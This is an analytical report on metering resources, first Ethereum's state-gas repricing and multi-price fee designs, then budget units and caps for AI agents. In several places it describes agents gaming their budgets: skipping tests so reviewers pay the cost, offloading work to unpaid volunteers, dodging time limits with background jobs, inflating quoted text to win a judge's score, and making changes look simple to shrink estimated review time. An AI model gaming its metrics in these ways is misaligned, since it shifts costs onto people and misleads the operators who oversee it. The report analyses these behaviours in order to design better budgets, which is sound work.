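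Unlike processor time, which a block uses only once, state accumulates because each new account stays on every node's disk indefinitely. In *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, Heimbach and Babel (2026) measured about 30 GB of new state on Ethereum in 2025. Simple transfers of money used 6.7% of the gas but caused 15.4% of this growth. One reason, shown in the table, is that Ethereum charges nothing extra when a transfer to an unused address creates an account.

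EIP-8037 will charge 1,530 gas per byte of new state. An account takes up 120 bytes, so a transfer that creates one will cost 183,600 gas on top of the usual 21,000. The proposal also counts state gas separately from other gas, and the shared fee will follow the larger of the two counts instead of their sum.

Suppose the target is 100 million gas, and a block uses 90 million for ordinary work and 20 million for new state. If the two are added together, the total is 10% above the target, and the fee rises by 1.25%. If they are counted separately, the fee depends on the larger amount, which is 10% below the target, so the fee falls by 1.25%. Counting separately therefore allows more of both. But if state gas exceeds the target, the fee rises for everyone, including users who create no state.

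EIP-8037 is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam, which also raises the price of several operations that read or change existing state. In *EIP-8007*, Silva and Dietrichs (2025) list the changes and note that developers declined a fuller version of separate metering for this upgrade. They add that arithmetic needs no new prices, because nodes can now run transactions in parallel and process arithmetic fast enough.

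The new prices will break some existing programs. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes a replay of past transactions under the new prices. Most were unaffected and many of the rest only need a higher gas limit, but some contracts fail because their code contains the old gas amounts.

Glamsterdam went live on a first test network in October. According to the Ethereum Foundation (2026), developers then postponed the next test, on a network called Hoodi, after the security firm ChainSecurity found projects that the new charges would leave vulnerable. They have since decided to go ahead with the rules unchanged, as *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) also reports. The main network, which handles real money, still uses one meter.

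Elowsson (2026) warned in *Failure modes in EIP-8037 and state-gas scaling* that using two meters under one price could lose much of the expected capacity gain. The gain depends on users spending about equally on state and on everything else. If they don't, one meter reaches its target while the other is well short.

### One price or several: a worked example

*More Meters or More Prices?* (Wu and Leonardos, 2026) illustrates the problem with two resources, execution and state, each with a target of 2 gas per block. At a price of p per unit, users want p^(−1/4) units of execution and p^(−1/2) units of state, so demand for state is more sensitive to price. The meter counts a unit of execution as 1 gas and a unit of state as 4.

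With one shared fee of b per unit of gas, a unit of state costs 4b, so users want (4b)^(−1/2) units. Each unit uses 4 gas, so state uses 2b^(−1/2) gas in total, which equals its target of 2 when b = 1. At this fee, execution uses only 1 gas, half its target. Execution would reach its target if the fee fell to 1/16, but state would then use 8 gas, four times its target, so the fee stays at 1.

Developers could fix this by changing how much gas they charge for state while keeping a single gas price. Suppose they count a unit of state as 64 gas instead of 4 and raise the state target from 2 gas to 32, so that the target allows the same physical amount of state. At a shared fee of 1/16 per gas, a unit of state still costs 4, and both resources reach their targets.

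This works only while demand stays the same. If users want 10% more execution, the fee has to rise by 46% to bring execution back to its target. The price of state also rises by 46%, so its use falls 17% below target even though demand for state has not changed.

With separate fees, the original meter is good enough. A fee of 1 for state and 1/16 for execution brings the use of each resource to its target of 2.

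In the last step, using one resource also uses another. Glamsterdam requires each block to include a list of the accounts and storage it touched, so execution produces data that nodes must send to one another. Suppose each unit of execution produces 1/4 gas of data, and other users' demand keeps the data fee at 1. A unit of execution then costs the execution fee plus 1/4. Even if the execution fee is zero, users want only (1/4)^(−1/4) = 4^(1/4) ≈ 1.41 units, or 71% of the target.

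| | Execution fee | State fee | Execution used (target 2) | State used (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared fee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Separate fees | 1/16 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate fees, execution produces data | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |

Filling the target in the last row would require an execution fee of −3/16, which means paying people to run programs. If a block also runs out of room for data, nodes can leave out the excess data only by leaving out the execution that produces it.

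The last row has unused room because the target of 2 was too high for execution that uses data, not because the prices are wrong. Other users are willing to pay 1 for a unit of data gas, so an operation that produces a quarter of a unit should cost at least 1/4.

### Estimating demand

To find out how much this matters on the real network, Wu and Leonardos needed to know how strongly users respond to the price of each resource. Ethereum raised its block limit in February, July and November 2025. The extra room lowered the fee, so they compared the fee and the use of each resource in the 35 days before and after an increase. They left out November because developers expanded blobs, a separate and cheaper space for data, at about the same time.

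In July the fee fell by about 59% and execution rose by 21.8%, an elasticity of 0.22. (Wu and Leonardos leave off the minus sign.) In February the fee fell by 88% but execution rose by only 2.3%, an elasticity of 0.01. They averaged the two increases and made a small adjustment to match the response of total gas:

| Resource | Elasticity | Extra use if its price halves |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 0.121 | 9% |
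| Data | 0.229 | 17% |
| State | 0.335 | 26% |

The execution figure is weak because it averages two very different values, 0.01 and 0.22. Demand may also have changed for reasons other than the increase, and there was no comparable network without an increase to check against. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers, because state was also the most sensitive resource and execution the least with measuring periods of 21, 60 and 75 days.

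The larger gap is that the data cannot show whether people would substitute one resource for another if only one became more expensive, because all the prices moved together. Wu and Leonardos explicitly assume they would not, so that demand for each resource depends only on its own price.

The month they excluded, November, gives a reason to doubt this. Data use responded much less to the falling fee that month than it did on average in the other two increases, and they suggest that cheaper blobs drew some of the data away. If users also switch between execution, data and state, a higher fee for state would reduce demand for state by more than the model predicts and shift some of that demand to execution and data.

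### What separate prices gained

Wu and Leonardos simulated each design on the same 32 versions of a week's demand, built from real blocks from April and May 2026. The table shows the results when nodes have 4 seconds to send a block and 5 seconds to execute it. The target for state growth was 120 GiB (about 129 GB) a year.

| Design | Execution per block (million gas) | State growth (GiB a year) | Blocks at or near a limit |
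|---|---|---|---|
| Two meters, one price, state at 1,530 gas per byte | 92.6 | 403 | 8.8% |
| The same, with state at 5,100 gas per byte | 69.4 | 122 | 9.0% |
| The same, with the state meter rescaled | 174.7 | 86 | 4.0% |
| Three meters, three prices | 221.4 | 120 | 3.0% |

The first row keeps the price per byte from EIP-8037 at a much higher block limit, and state grows more than three times as fast as intended. The second row corrects this by charging more for state, but state use then determines the fee, which is high enough to drive out execution. The third row rescales the meter as the example does and does much better, but with one fee for everything, both resources still fall short of their targets on average.

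In this setup, charging three prices allowed 27% more execution than the rescaled meter, the strongest one-price design at a similar level of congestion. Across the five ways of dividing the 9 seconds, the gain ranged from 4% to 34%. Three prices also allowed about three times as much execution as the design in the second row, the only one-price design that kept state close to its goal.

A single price can also support high volumes if crowded blocks are acceptable. With a higher target and a different rule for adjusting the fee, the rescaled design averaged 244 million gas of execution, but about 40% of its blocks were near a limit.

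Several things make the size of the gain uncertain. Wu and Leonardos chose the targets for the three-price design after testing many on the same simulated weeks, which favours that design. The execution targets they tested were 7 to 9 times current use, far beyond anything in the data. They left out the market for blobs and the cost of changing wallets and other software. Their co-author Maria Inês Silva, of the Ethereum Foundation, helped write both EIP-8037 and the version of EIP-7999 that they tested. Three prices still came out ahead with all four sets of elasticities they tried, though the largest gains shrank with the longer measuring periods.

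### Where agents differ

Computation is unusually easy to meter on Ethereum. Programs can use only about 100 different instructions, and a node cannot run an instruction without adding its gas to the count. The sender of a transaction automatically pays for everything it sets off, including work done by other people's contracts. Even so, developers have repeatedly changed the price of reading stored data since 2016.

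An AI agent has no fixed list of operations, and its token meter misses much of the work it causes. More meters would help only with the resources someone has thought to measure. Agents also make the assumption about substitution harder to accept, because an agent short of tokens can leave checking to a reviewer mid-task.

If a transaction runs out of gas, Ethereum undoes every change it made, though the sender still pays for the gas. By contrast, the messages an agent has sent stay in people's inboxes even if it runs out of tokens halfway through a task.

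## Which unit to count

Ethereum can charge for every operation because its programs use a fixed list of instructions. Anyone who budgets an AI agent has to count something simpler, and each choice leaves something out. Five questions help to compare the options:

1. How much of the full cost does the unit cover?
2. What is the cheapest uncounted thing the agent could use instead?
3. Can the agent alter the reading?
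4. What does measuring cost?
5. Can the operator trace the cost to the agent that caused it?

The table gives short answers for seven units. The composite estimate uses exchange rates to add up tokens, machines and people's time, like the full cost in the bug example.

| Unit | Share of full cost covered | Cheapest uncounted substitute | Can the agent alter the reading? | Cost of measuring | Traceable to the agent? |
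|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Almost none | More work per request | No | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Actions | Little | One script in place of many steps | No, but it decides how much each action does | Almost nothing | Mostly |
| Tokens | The model's work | Free websites, shared servers, people's time | No, if the provider counts | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Money | Whatever the operator pays for by use | Anything free to the operator | No, if the seller counts | Low | Mostly |
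| Running time | Machine time and delay | Several machines at once | Partly | Almost nothing | Poorly |
| Reviewer minutes | Often the largest part | Tokens, machines, other people's time | Indirectly | High | Usually |
| Composite estimate | Most of it | Whatever the estimate prices too low | Indirectly | High | Only as well as its weakest part |

### The same bug in every unit

Suppose one prompt starts the work on either route of the bug example, A with a tested fix or B with an untested one.

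| Unit | Route A | Route B | Lower reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Actions by the agent | More | Fewer | B |
| Tokens, in dollars | $1.80 | $0.30 | B |
| Money for tokens and servers | $1.90 | $0.70 | B |
| Running time until the agent submits | Longer | Shorter | B |
| Running time until the fix is accepted | About 15 min | At least 45 min | A |
| Reviewer minutes | 5 | 45 | A |
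| Composite estimate | $6.90 | $45.70 | A |

Adding server costs to the token bill does not change the ranking. Route A has a lower total only in units that include the reviewer's work, either directly or as delay.

The share of the full cost that a unit covers also depends on what the agent does. Tokens make up 26% of the full cost on route A but less than 1% on route B. An operator who compared the token meter with the full cost while agents were testing their fixes would therefore overestimate how much the meter covers once the agents start to skimp on testing.

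Route A is cheaper on the composite estimate only if the operator knows how long each review took. If the operator instead charges every fix for an average 25-minute review, route A costs $26.90 and route B, the untested fix, costs $25.70. With measured times, route A would still be cheaper even if the price of a reviewer's minute were wrong by a factor of 30, so measuring the minutes matters far more for this decision than pricing them accurately.

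### Disputed answers

**Actions.** An agent can lower an accurate count of actions by putting more work into each one. Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their expense budgets. An agent can look up one employee at a time, which takes 20 rounds with the model, or write a script that does all 20 lookups in one action. The script is better, since it also saves the agent from reading thousands of expense items. But an action budget would show a 95% saving even though the expense system answered the same 20 lookups.

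Actions also differ in size between agents. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a coding contest between AI models, gives each agent 50 steps per session but warns that the same number of steps can use different amounts of computing. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) charges a flat 20 credits for each standard action by its business agents. That price is easy to predict, but it has the same weakness as GitHub's price per session.

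A dollar budget can cover more than tokens. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* adds the price of each outside tool call to the cost of the model's tokens. This gives an agent a reason not to waste paid searches, but visits to a free website still add nothing to the total.

*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) describes a program that finds scientific papers for 0.6 cents a question and matches the score of a rival that costs 6 cents. The program calls a small model twice per question, once to plan the searches and once to rank the results, and a free search service runs the searches. The 0.6 cents does not include whatever those searches cost the service.

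Dollar figures also depend on the method of calculation. Zhao and colleagues priced their runs without any discount for cached tokens. By that method, the $1.80 bill calculated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2 would be $17.40. Budgeting from actual invoices avoids this problem, but they may arrive too late to stop an agent.

**Running time.** Time is easy to measure, but an agent can often get around a time limit. *ProgramBench* (2026), a test in which models rebuild programs from scratch, stops any action that lasts more than three minutes. Models can start a long job in the background and check on it later, so each action stays within the limit while the job keeps running.

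Time is also hard to trace, since an agent can lose time waiting for a shared server to finish someone else's job. *The Default Trap* (2026), a study of agents' plans, compares costs by calls and tokens because elapsed time can include infrastructure pauses.

**Reviewer minutes.** Unlike a token budget, a budget that counts only reviewer minutes leaves out the cost of tokens. An agent on this budget would spend $50 of tokens to save a reviewer one minute, worth $1. It could also ask the user or another team to check the work, if nobody recorded their time.

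### The case for a narrow unit

Tokens are the strongest example of a narrow unit. The provider already counts them for billing, and the agent cannot change that count. If two colleagues disagree about how many tokens an agent used, they can look it up. If an agent stops because it has supposedly used up 40 minutes of other people's attention, its developer has much more room to dispute the figure.

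A narrow unit is also enough to stop runaway spending. A working token or dollar cap would have ended the $2,150 accident in Khan's catalogue of overruns early, even if it counted nothing else. *CodeClash* (2025), a tournament for coding agents, allows each agent 30 turns and $1 of tokens per round. The dollar limit is there partly to prevent waste such as loading whole files into the record. Agents almost never reach it, though some models often run out of turns.

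Software still has to enforce the cap. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models use outside tools, found that models given the price and the remaining budget did not reliably make fewer calls as the price rose.

Broad units can also become too vague to be useful. Microsoft used to rate the processing speed of its rented machines with a single number, the Azure compute unit. *Azure compute unit (ACU)* explains that the company stopped publishing it because it gave customers too little information about performance "across various attributes". Microsoft now recommends that customers run their own work on a machine to see how it performs. Since a single number was too vague even for computers alone, one that also covers people's attention is unlikely to be more informative.

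### The case for a broad unit

Anyone who uses a narrow unit has to check which uncounted resources agents start to use instead. Borthwick's experiments show how this happens under a dollar budget. An AI model repeatedly rewrote a program that called other models, with instructions to get the highest score at a set average cost per question. That cost included only the program's own model calls. It left out the time taken and the tokens used by a separate model, which judged most of the answers from passages that the program quoted.

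Borthwick had to respond to heavy use of three uncounted resources, with a new limit on the first and changes to the instructions about the other two:

- **The judge's reading.** Quoting more text raised the score, so the passages grew to an average of 1,257 characters per paper, and about 4,700 or more for one paper in ten. Borthwick limited them to 2,500 characters. In the next comparable run the average was 840, and the new program cut its own passages off at 2,400.
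- **Time per question.** The instructions gave a limit of 30 minutes and added that it would probably not matter. Programs then made many slow searches, and one lost 21 points because it ran out of time. Borthwick deleted the remark and left the limit.
- **Time to rewrite the program.** Each rewriting session had a 60-minute limit that the instructions did not mention. With a newer model, the first ten sessions averaged 38 minutes, and one reached the limit and crashed the run. After Borthwick added one line stating the limit, the average fell to 10 minutes.

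This is the most direct evidence so far that an AI system working to a dollar budget will use up resources the budget leaves out. It does not show that a tighter budget makes this worse, because quoting more text raised the score at any budget. The limits worked well once Borthwick stated them, but Borthwick noticed the problems because they made the experiment more expensive or broke it. If the programs had used up volunteers' time instead, the experiment would not have revealed it.

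A composite estimate would include such resources from the start, but that requires putting numbers on them. El-Ramly's formula for the cost of agent-written software leaves its constants as symbols, so nobody can calculate a budget from it yet. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, sells a composite unit based on the number and complexity of Devin's actions and its time on a rented machine. Cognition's description of the unit does not mention the time people spend checking Devin's work.

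Records of an agent's work allow only rough estimates of people's time. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* describes a model that reads each finished session and estimates how many hours of engineering it was worth. The company reports a correlation of 0.74 on a logarithmic scale, which leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. Cognition considers this good enough for totals across many sessions, where errors can cancel out, but not for individual sessions. Estimates of review time would probably have similar errors, so using them to charge a single agent would often be unfair.

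An agent can also manipulate the estimate in a way that it can't manipulate a token count. If a model predicts review time from how a change looks, the agent can reduce the review time counted against its budget by making the change look simple.

### Budgets in risk

All seven units can miss irreversible harm, such as a deleted database. Several 2026 proposals give agents a separate budget for it.

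*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a budget for military agents that counts how irreversible their actions are. Each action gets a score from 0, for something fully reversible such as reading a database, to 1, for transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon. When the total reaches a limit, a person has to authorise the agent again. Adding the scores treats ten actions rated 0.1 as equal to one weapons-release authorisation, which is hard to defend.

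*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) avoids that sum by setting six separate ceilings, including limits on the number of irreversible effects, the cost of computing, and the "blast radius", a measure of how much of an organisation's systems the agent may affect. An agent that hands work to another agent cannot pass on a higher ceiling than its own, and whatever it has already used still counts.

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, counts in dollars and charges each action for the loss likely to remain after every refund and repair. In a simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company was willing to risk $250,000 in total. A price alert prompted many of them to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, but the total risk exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. A shared budget kept the total within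 the limit in every run by refusing most of the orders in the rush.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) also charges for each action, using a reserve like an insurer's. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected insured loss for each task from the agent's log, the customer's assets and the insurance terms.

These budgets count harm that token budgets leave out, but they count few of the resources a task ordinarily uses. Routes A and B would probably score about the same, since a person reviews both fixes before either can do damage. Chen's rules treat an email to an outsider as a serious action, so a message to a volunteer maintainer would use up some of the budget. The amount would depend on the harm the email could do, not on how long the maintainer spends reading it.

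The easiest uncounted substitute for an agent to use is often a person's approval. When Chen asked three models to remove a database table on a budget too small to allow it, they referred the decision to a person between 1.8 and 3.0 times per run on average. A risk budget can therefore add to the approval requests that users of coding agents already accept almost without reading. Mohammadi also limits the number of approvals. In the simulation, allowing 50 approvals per period let 93% of the orders that came after the rush go ahead.

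All of these schemes prevent the agent from setting the charges, but an agent may still choose actions whose charges are too low. Chen's scheme required a reserve of 1.5 times the amount above $50, so a $500 refund needed 675 units and a budget of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons needed no reserve, because none exceeded $50. Chen fixed this by adding up the payments to one customer before charging for them, so the coupons also need 675 units and the budget blocks them.

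Keeping the record takes almost no time, about 2.6 millionths of a second per entry in Mohammadi's ledger, not counting the time to save it to disk. Deciding the charges takes more work, because it relies on expert judgement and on loss data that barely exists yet. Experts accepted 295 of Xu and colleagues' 300 loss estimates unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable. Predicting which runs will go wrong is harder. On 5,000 coding runs, Xu and colleagues' risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

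Charging too little is also worse than charging too much. When Mohammadi halved the correct charges, 32% of runs exceeded the limit without warning. Charging four times too much let only 5% of the proposed business through, but a company would notice that. For the same reason, when nobody knows how long reviews take, it is safer to guess high in a composite estimate.

Tracing works well within one organisation, because the ledger records which agent, project and customer each charge belongs to. But Muruaga's limits apply to a single session, so an attacker can get past them by spreading a forbidden sequence of actions over two sessions.

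### Choosing a unit for a purpose

Tokens or dollars are the best unit for an emergency stop, where speed and certainty matter more than coverage. Requests suit short questions of similar size from customers who want to know the price in advance. Counting actions works best when the action itself burdens someone else, such as sending an email, because each email counted is one that lands in somebody's inbox. Running time makes sense for a machine that other people are waiting to use.

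Reviewer minutes are useful for comparing ways of working. A company could time the reviews of 100 tested and 100 untested fixes, then decide whether to require tests without timing every later review. A composite estimate suits decisions about many tasks, such as which agent to use next quarter, because random errors in single estimates partly cancel. A risk budget has to limit irreversible actions before they happen, even if the risk estimates are rough.

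No unit passes all five tests, because software can easily and exactly count only what passes through it. This includes tokens but not a reviewer's effort to understand a change. Counting that effort requires either asking people to record their time, which takes up more of it, or using an estimate that agents can influence.

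## Which combinations of budgets hold

Since every unit leaves something out, an operator can count several, either by converting them into one total or by capping each separately. The bug example can test both designs and the extra rules an operator might add. The test assumes an agent that always takes whichever permitted route uses the least of the counted resources, although most agents economise less consistently.

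### One total or separate caps

Route A, the tested fix, uses $1.80 of tokens, 10 server minutes and 5 reviewer minutes. Route B, the untested fix, uses $0.30 of tokens, 40 server minutes and 45 reviewer minutes. With server minutes at $0.01, B saves $1.20 on tokens and servers but takes 40 more reviewer minutes, so the agent will test its fix if reviewer time is priced above 3 cents a minute. An operator who can't decide whether a reviewer's minute is worth 50 cents or $2 gets the right route either way. The server price matters even less, since leaving servers out of the total would raise the break-even reviewer price only to 3.75 cents.

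A rough price for reviewer minutes is enough here because B uses nine times as many of them as A. A shortcut that saved $1.50 of tokens and took only two more reviewer minutes would be worth taking if a minute were worth 50 cents, but not if it were worth $1. Pricing mistakes in such close cases lose little money. An operator who set the price at 50 cents when the true value was $1 would lose 50 cents per fix.

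Separate caps need no exchange rates. With caps of $2 for tokens, 60 minutes for servers and 10 minutes for the reviewer, B exceeds the reviewer cap, so the agent has to choose A. But unused budget under one cap cannot cover a shortage under another. If a change to the login code takes 20 minutes to review however well the agent tests it, the 10-minute cap blocks it even with 50 server minutes to spare, while a single total of $30 would allow it.

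### A route that no cap covers

In route C, the agent describes the bug to the volunteers who maintain a library the program uses, asks them to find the fault, and applies their answer. This uses $0.40 of tokens, 10 server minutes, 5 reviewer minutes and 60 minutes of the volunteers' time, which the budget doesn't count. C stays within every cap, and its counted cost is $5.50, compared with $6.90 for A. If a volunteer's minute is also worth a dollar, C's full cost is $65.50, which is more than B's $45.70.

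Both designs therefore lead the agent to the worst of the three routes. Better exchange rates would not help, because A and C use the same number of server and reviewer minutes. The only counted difference is that C uses $1.40 less in tokens, so C is cheaper whatever the other prices are.

One fix is to close every channel the operator has not listed. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed set of security rules for agents that work together, allows an agent to do only what someone has explicitly permitted and, where several policies apply, only what all of them permit. An agent limited to the code, the test servers and its assigned reviewer could not write to the volunteers.

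Another repair is to charge for each outside contact. Any charge above $1.40 makes C dearer than A. The table uses $1.50.

| Budget | Route A | Route B | Route C | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only, $2 cap | $1.80 | $0.30 | $0.40 | B |
| One total | $6.90 | $45.70 | $5.50 | C |
| Separate caps | $6.90 | Over a cap | $5.50 | C |
| Separate caps, unlisted channels closed | $6.90 | Over a cap | Closed | A |
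| Separate caps, $1.50 per outside contact | $6.90 | Over a cap | $7.00 | A |

The two repairs work equally well with a single total, but they have different weaknesses. Closing channels also blocks useful work. When Muruaga tested a system that restricts agents to approved actions, among other checks, the agents' scores for useful work fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. A listed channel can also lead to an unlisted one, as when OpenAI's agents tried to reach other websites through Wikimedia's public tools.

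The $1.50 charge works here only because C saves less than that, $1.40, on this bug. If finding the fault took $20 of tokens, the agent would pay the charge and use up the volunteers' hour. A charge of $60, the value of that hour, would prevent this in both cases, but it would be far too high for a question that takes two minutes to answer.

A flat charge per message also encourages the agent to put more into each message. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026), which trains coding models to ask questions within a budget, counts each question separately for this reason. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* (2026) charges for messages of more than 100 words from the agent or 50 from the user, so an agent can't avoid the charge by asking a short question that needs a long answer. The time a message takes also depends on how many people receive it. If 500 readers of a mailing list each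 take half a minute to decide a message isn't for them, it uses 250 minutes.

Using both repairs together covers more than either does alone, because the operator charges for the channels on the list and the agent can't use the ones nobody has thought of.

### Charging the initiator

A charge for contacting outsiders has little effect if an agent can get another agent to make the contact. Suppose the agent working on the bug hands it to a second agent, which has its own budget and writes to the volunteers. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records which agent made a call but not which agent started the task. In such a log, the first agent appears to have used only a few cents of tokens. If the agent that starts a task pays for it, the second agent's tokens and the charge for the contact come out of the first agent's budget.

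Operating systems had this problem long before AI agents. In the 1990s, a single process (a running program) on a web server often handled hundreds of visitors at once, but the operating system recorded processor time by process. The operating system also did much of the work for each visitor, and counted that work toward whichever process was running, or toward none.

*Resource Containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) separates the account charged for work from the program that does it. The paper's web server opens an account, called a container, for each visitor's connection, and the operating system charges all work for that connection to it. When the server hands a request to a helper program, it also passes on the container, so the helper's processor time is charged to the same account.

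On an unmodified system, four simultaneous requests to helper programs left the main server with only 40% of the processor, and it delivered ordinary pages at 44% of its maximum rate. Containers let an operator limit all such requests together, because a container cannot exceed the limit of the container around it. Each accounting operation took between one and three microseconds, compared with 338 microseconds to serve a page.

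Linux has a similar mechanism called control groups, in which a new process inherits the limits of the process that created it. *Houdini's Escape* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2019) found that these limits miss some of the work a group causes elsewhere in the system. In its experiments, one group used up to 200 times its processor limit and slowed some programs in other groups by 95%. These were deliberate attacks, so the figures show what was possible at the time, not what was usual. Route C has the same gap, because a limit on an agent and its helpers does not cover the volunteers the agent sets to work.

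Work can also be counted against the wrong budget by accident. The Linux documentation page *cgroup v2* warns that when several groups write to one file at the same time, "a significant portion of IOs are likely to be attributed incorrectly" (IOs are disk operations). Similarly, if three agents post in one bug tracker discussion and a maintainer spends half an hour on it, no record shows how much of that time went to each agent.

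*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records for agents that work across companies. The person who starts a task signs the first record, which sets a budget ceiling. Each agent that passes the task on adds a record, which can narrow the permissions but not widen them. The agent that finishes the task can add the cost and whether anyone verified the result. In a test with several agents, the scheme added 2.35 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of the running time. InterSAGE ties token records to an identity that includes the agent's operator.

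Either scheme could identify who should pay for the volunteers' hour, but somebody would still have to measure the hour. Prakash's final record is also optional, and the agent that did the work writes it.

### Dividing a budget among agents

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) limits what subordinate agents can spend by requiring that their shares never add up to more than the parent agent's budget. The parent keeps 10–15% as a reserve, and agents that finish early return what they did not use. With a $10 budget and a 10% reserve, three agents get $3 each. If one finishes for $2, the other two can draw on the $1 reserve and the $1 it returned.

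Ye and Tan tested this rule with teams of three agents that researched 50 topics, and no team broke it. But the rule limits only the shares, so an agent can still use more than its share. In one run, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it, because the software learns how many tokens a call to the model uses only when the call ends. The team's budget was 100,000 tokens, so even a 15% reserve would not have covered the extra 16,000. The team could stay within its budget only if the other agents left some of their shares unused.

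Giving each agent a ceiling is not enough to keep total spending within budget if nobody keeps a running balance. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out this weakness in Prakash's budget ceiling. If a parent agent with $5 gives two subordinates a ceiling of $5 each, both can obey their ceilings and together spend $10.

Muruaga's system does keep a running count. Its six ceilings cover irreversible effects, computing cost, the systems an agent may affect, how many times agents may pass a task on, how sensitive the data may be, and how far agents may combine actions in different domains. A subordinate inherits its parent's count, so if a ceiling is 10 units and the parent has used 4, the subordinate has at most 6 left. Muruaga's proof covers one chain of agents at a time. Two subordinates working in parallel under the same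 parent would have to share one count, because otherwise each could use 6.

Even a correct division of a budget can fail when messages get lost. In Zhu and Wang's example, a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and lets each of two workers make one.

1. One worker makes its payment.
2. The other sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator waits, assumes that this worker has failed, and gives its allowance to the worker that already paid.
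4. That worker makes another payment.
5. The delayed payment then goes through.

Three payments have gone out on a budget for two, although every division of the budget was correct. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the charge in place until the receiving service confirms either that the payment happened or that it never will. If nobody can find out which, that part of the budget is lost. They tested the proposal with model-checking software and simulated crashes, but not in a real deployment.

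The same caution applies to people. A maintainer who hasn't answered an agent's question after a day may still be working on it. If the agent got its charge back at that point, it could ask a second project, and two sets of volunteers would be looking for the same bug. Zhu and Wang's method also requires every protected action to pass through a single gateway, so an operator would have to send the agent's emails through it too.

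### Deposits and audits

Deposits can help when nobody can measure the work. Suppose the operator counts only tokens, but takes a deposit from the agent's budget for each fix and refunds it if the first version passes review. Route B's first version fails, so any deposit above $1.50 makes Route A cheaper, and nobody has to time the reviewer. If one in five tested fixes also fails its first review, the deposit must exceed about $1.88.

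Route C gets around this deposit, because the volunteers' fix passes review. The operator could take a second deposit for each outside contact and refund it if the recipient considers the question reasonable, as in the deposit-refund system for rubbish. If a recipient's silence counts as approval and only one volunteer in ten rejects a bad question, a $5 deposit costs the agent an average of 50 cents per bad question. The deposit would have to exceed $14 to outweigh the $1.40 saving. If silence counts as rejection, the agent loses its deposit on good questions that nobody got round to approving.

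Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, suggest that AI companies pay deposits, which would be refunded if a model turns out to be efficient or causes no safety problems. They cite the success of Michigan's bottle deposits, where 95% of bottles came back after a year. A shop can easily recognise a returned bottle, but deciding whether a question was worth a volunteer's time takes judgement. A minute spent deciding uses another dollar's worth of that time. Some projects may not want deposits. Stenberg, for example, rejected a refundable fee for curl's bug reports as too hostile.

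Most proposals for agents protect the customer. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes holding an agent's payment until the job succeeds, with the option of adding collateral or insurance, much like a performance bond in construction. Such a contract does not protect a volunteer who never signed it. Under the model in *Resourced Authority* (2026), a company loses part of a bond when someone verifies that its agent has caused harm. In return, its liability is capped at the bond as long as the agent stays within authorised limits. This could cover outsiders, though a single lost hour is probably too small for anyone to verify.

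Operators can also audit a random sample of runs by reading the logs and asking the people the agent contacted how long they spent. If an operator audits one run in 40 and charges $60 for the volunteers' hour when the audited run took route C, the expected charge for taking route C is $1.50, just enough to make route A cheaper. But the charge changes behaviour only if it affects training or the operator's choice of agent, because an agent that knows nothing about past audits has no reason to respond to them.

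Audits are more useful for finding channels that nobody has thought of. If agents use an unlisted channel in 5% of runs, a sample of 60 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one that uses it. Reading those logs at ten minutes each takes ten hours and, at a dollar a minute, costs $600. An auditor would need to read about 3,000 logs to have the same chance of finding a channel that agents use once in a thousand runs.

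### Idle allowances and complexity

A cap has to leave room for the hardest tasks, so much of it goes unused on the others. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the computer memory that coding agents used and found the same problem within a single task. In the most extreme case, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. A cap at the peak would leave more than 90% of that memory idle, while a cap at the average would stop the agent partway through and lose its progress. Zheng and colleagues propose setting limits for each command instead of the whole session, with the agent stating its needs in advance. In their first tests, this cut the slowest response times for high-priority work by 29%.

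Reserving money before each call similarly ties up funds. Khan calculates that a company spending $500 a day on 1,000 sessions would have to reserve $3,000 a day under the default method. Asking the provider for an exact token count reduces the reserve to roughly the actual cost, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Agents that share one budget leave less money unused than agents with separate budgets, but they have to stay in contact. Zhu and Wang prove that if the agents lose contact, they cannot all remain free to spend from the shared budget without risking an overrun. Either someone has to divide the budget in advance, which leaves some of it unused, or some agents have to wait.

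Limits can also leave work undone. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, agents limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision used 90% fewer tokens than agents with no token limit and six rounds. The limited agents solved 52.9% of 70 programming problems, compared with 60.0% for the others. That is a difference of five problems, which may be due to chance. If the difference is real and a person spends ten minutes on each extra failure, the failures cost 71 cents per problem, averaged over all 70 problems. The limits saved about 31,000 tokens per problem, worth 25 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's rate for fresh input and $1.25 at its output rate, so the saving may or may not be worth the extra failures.

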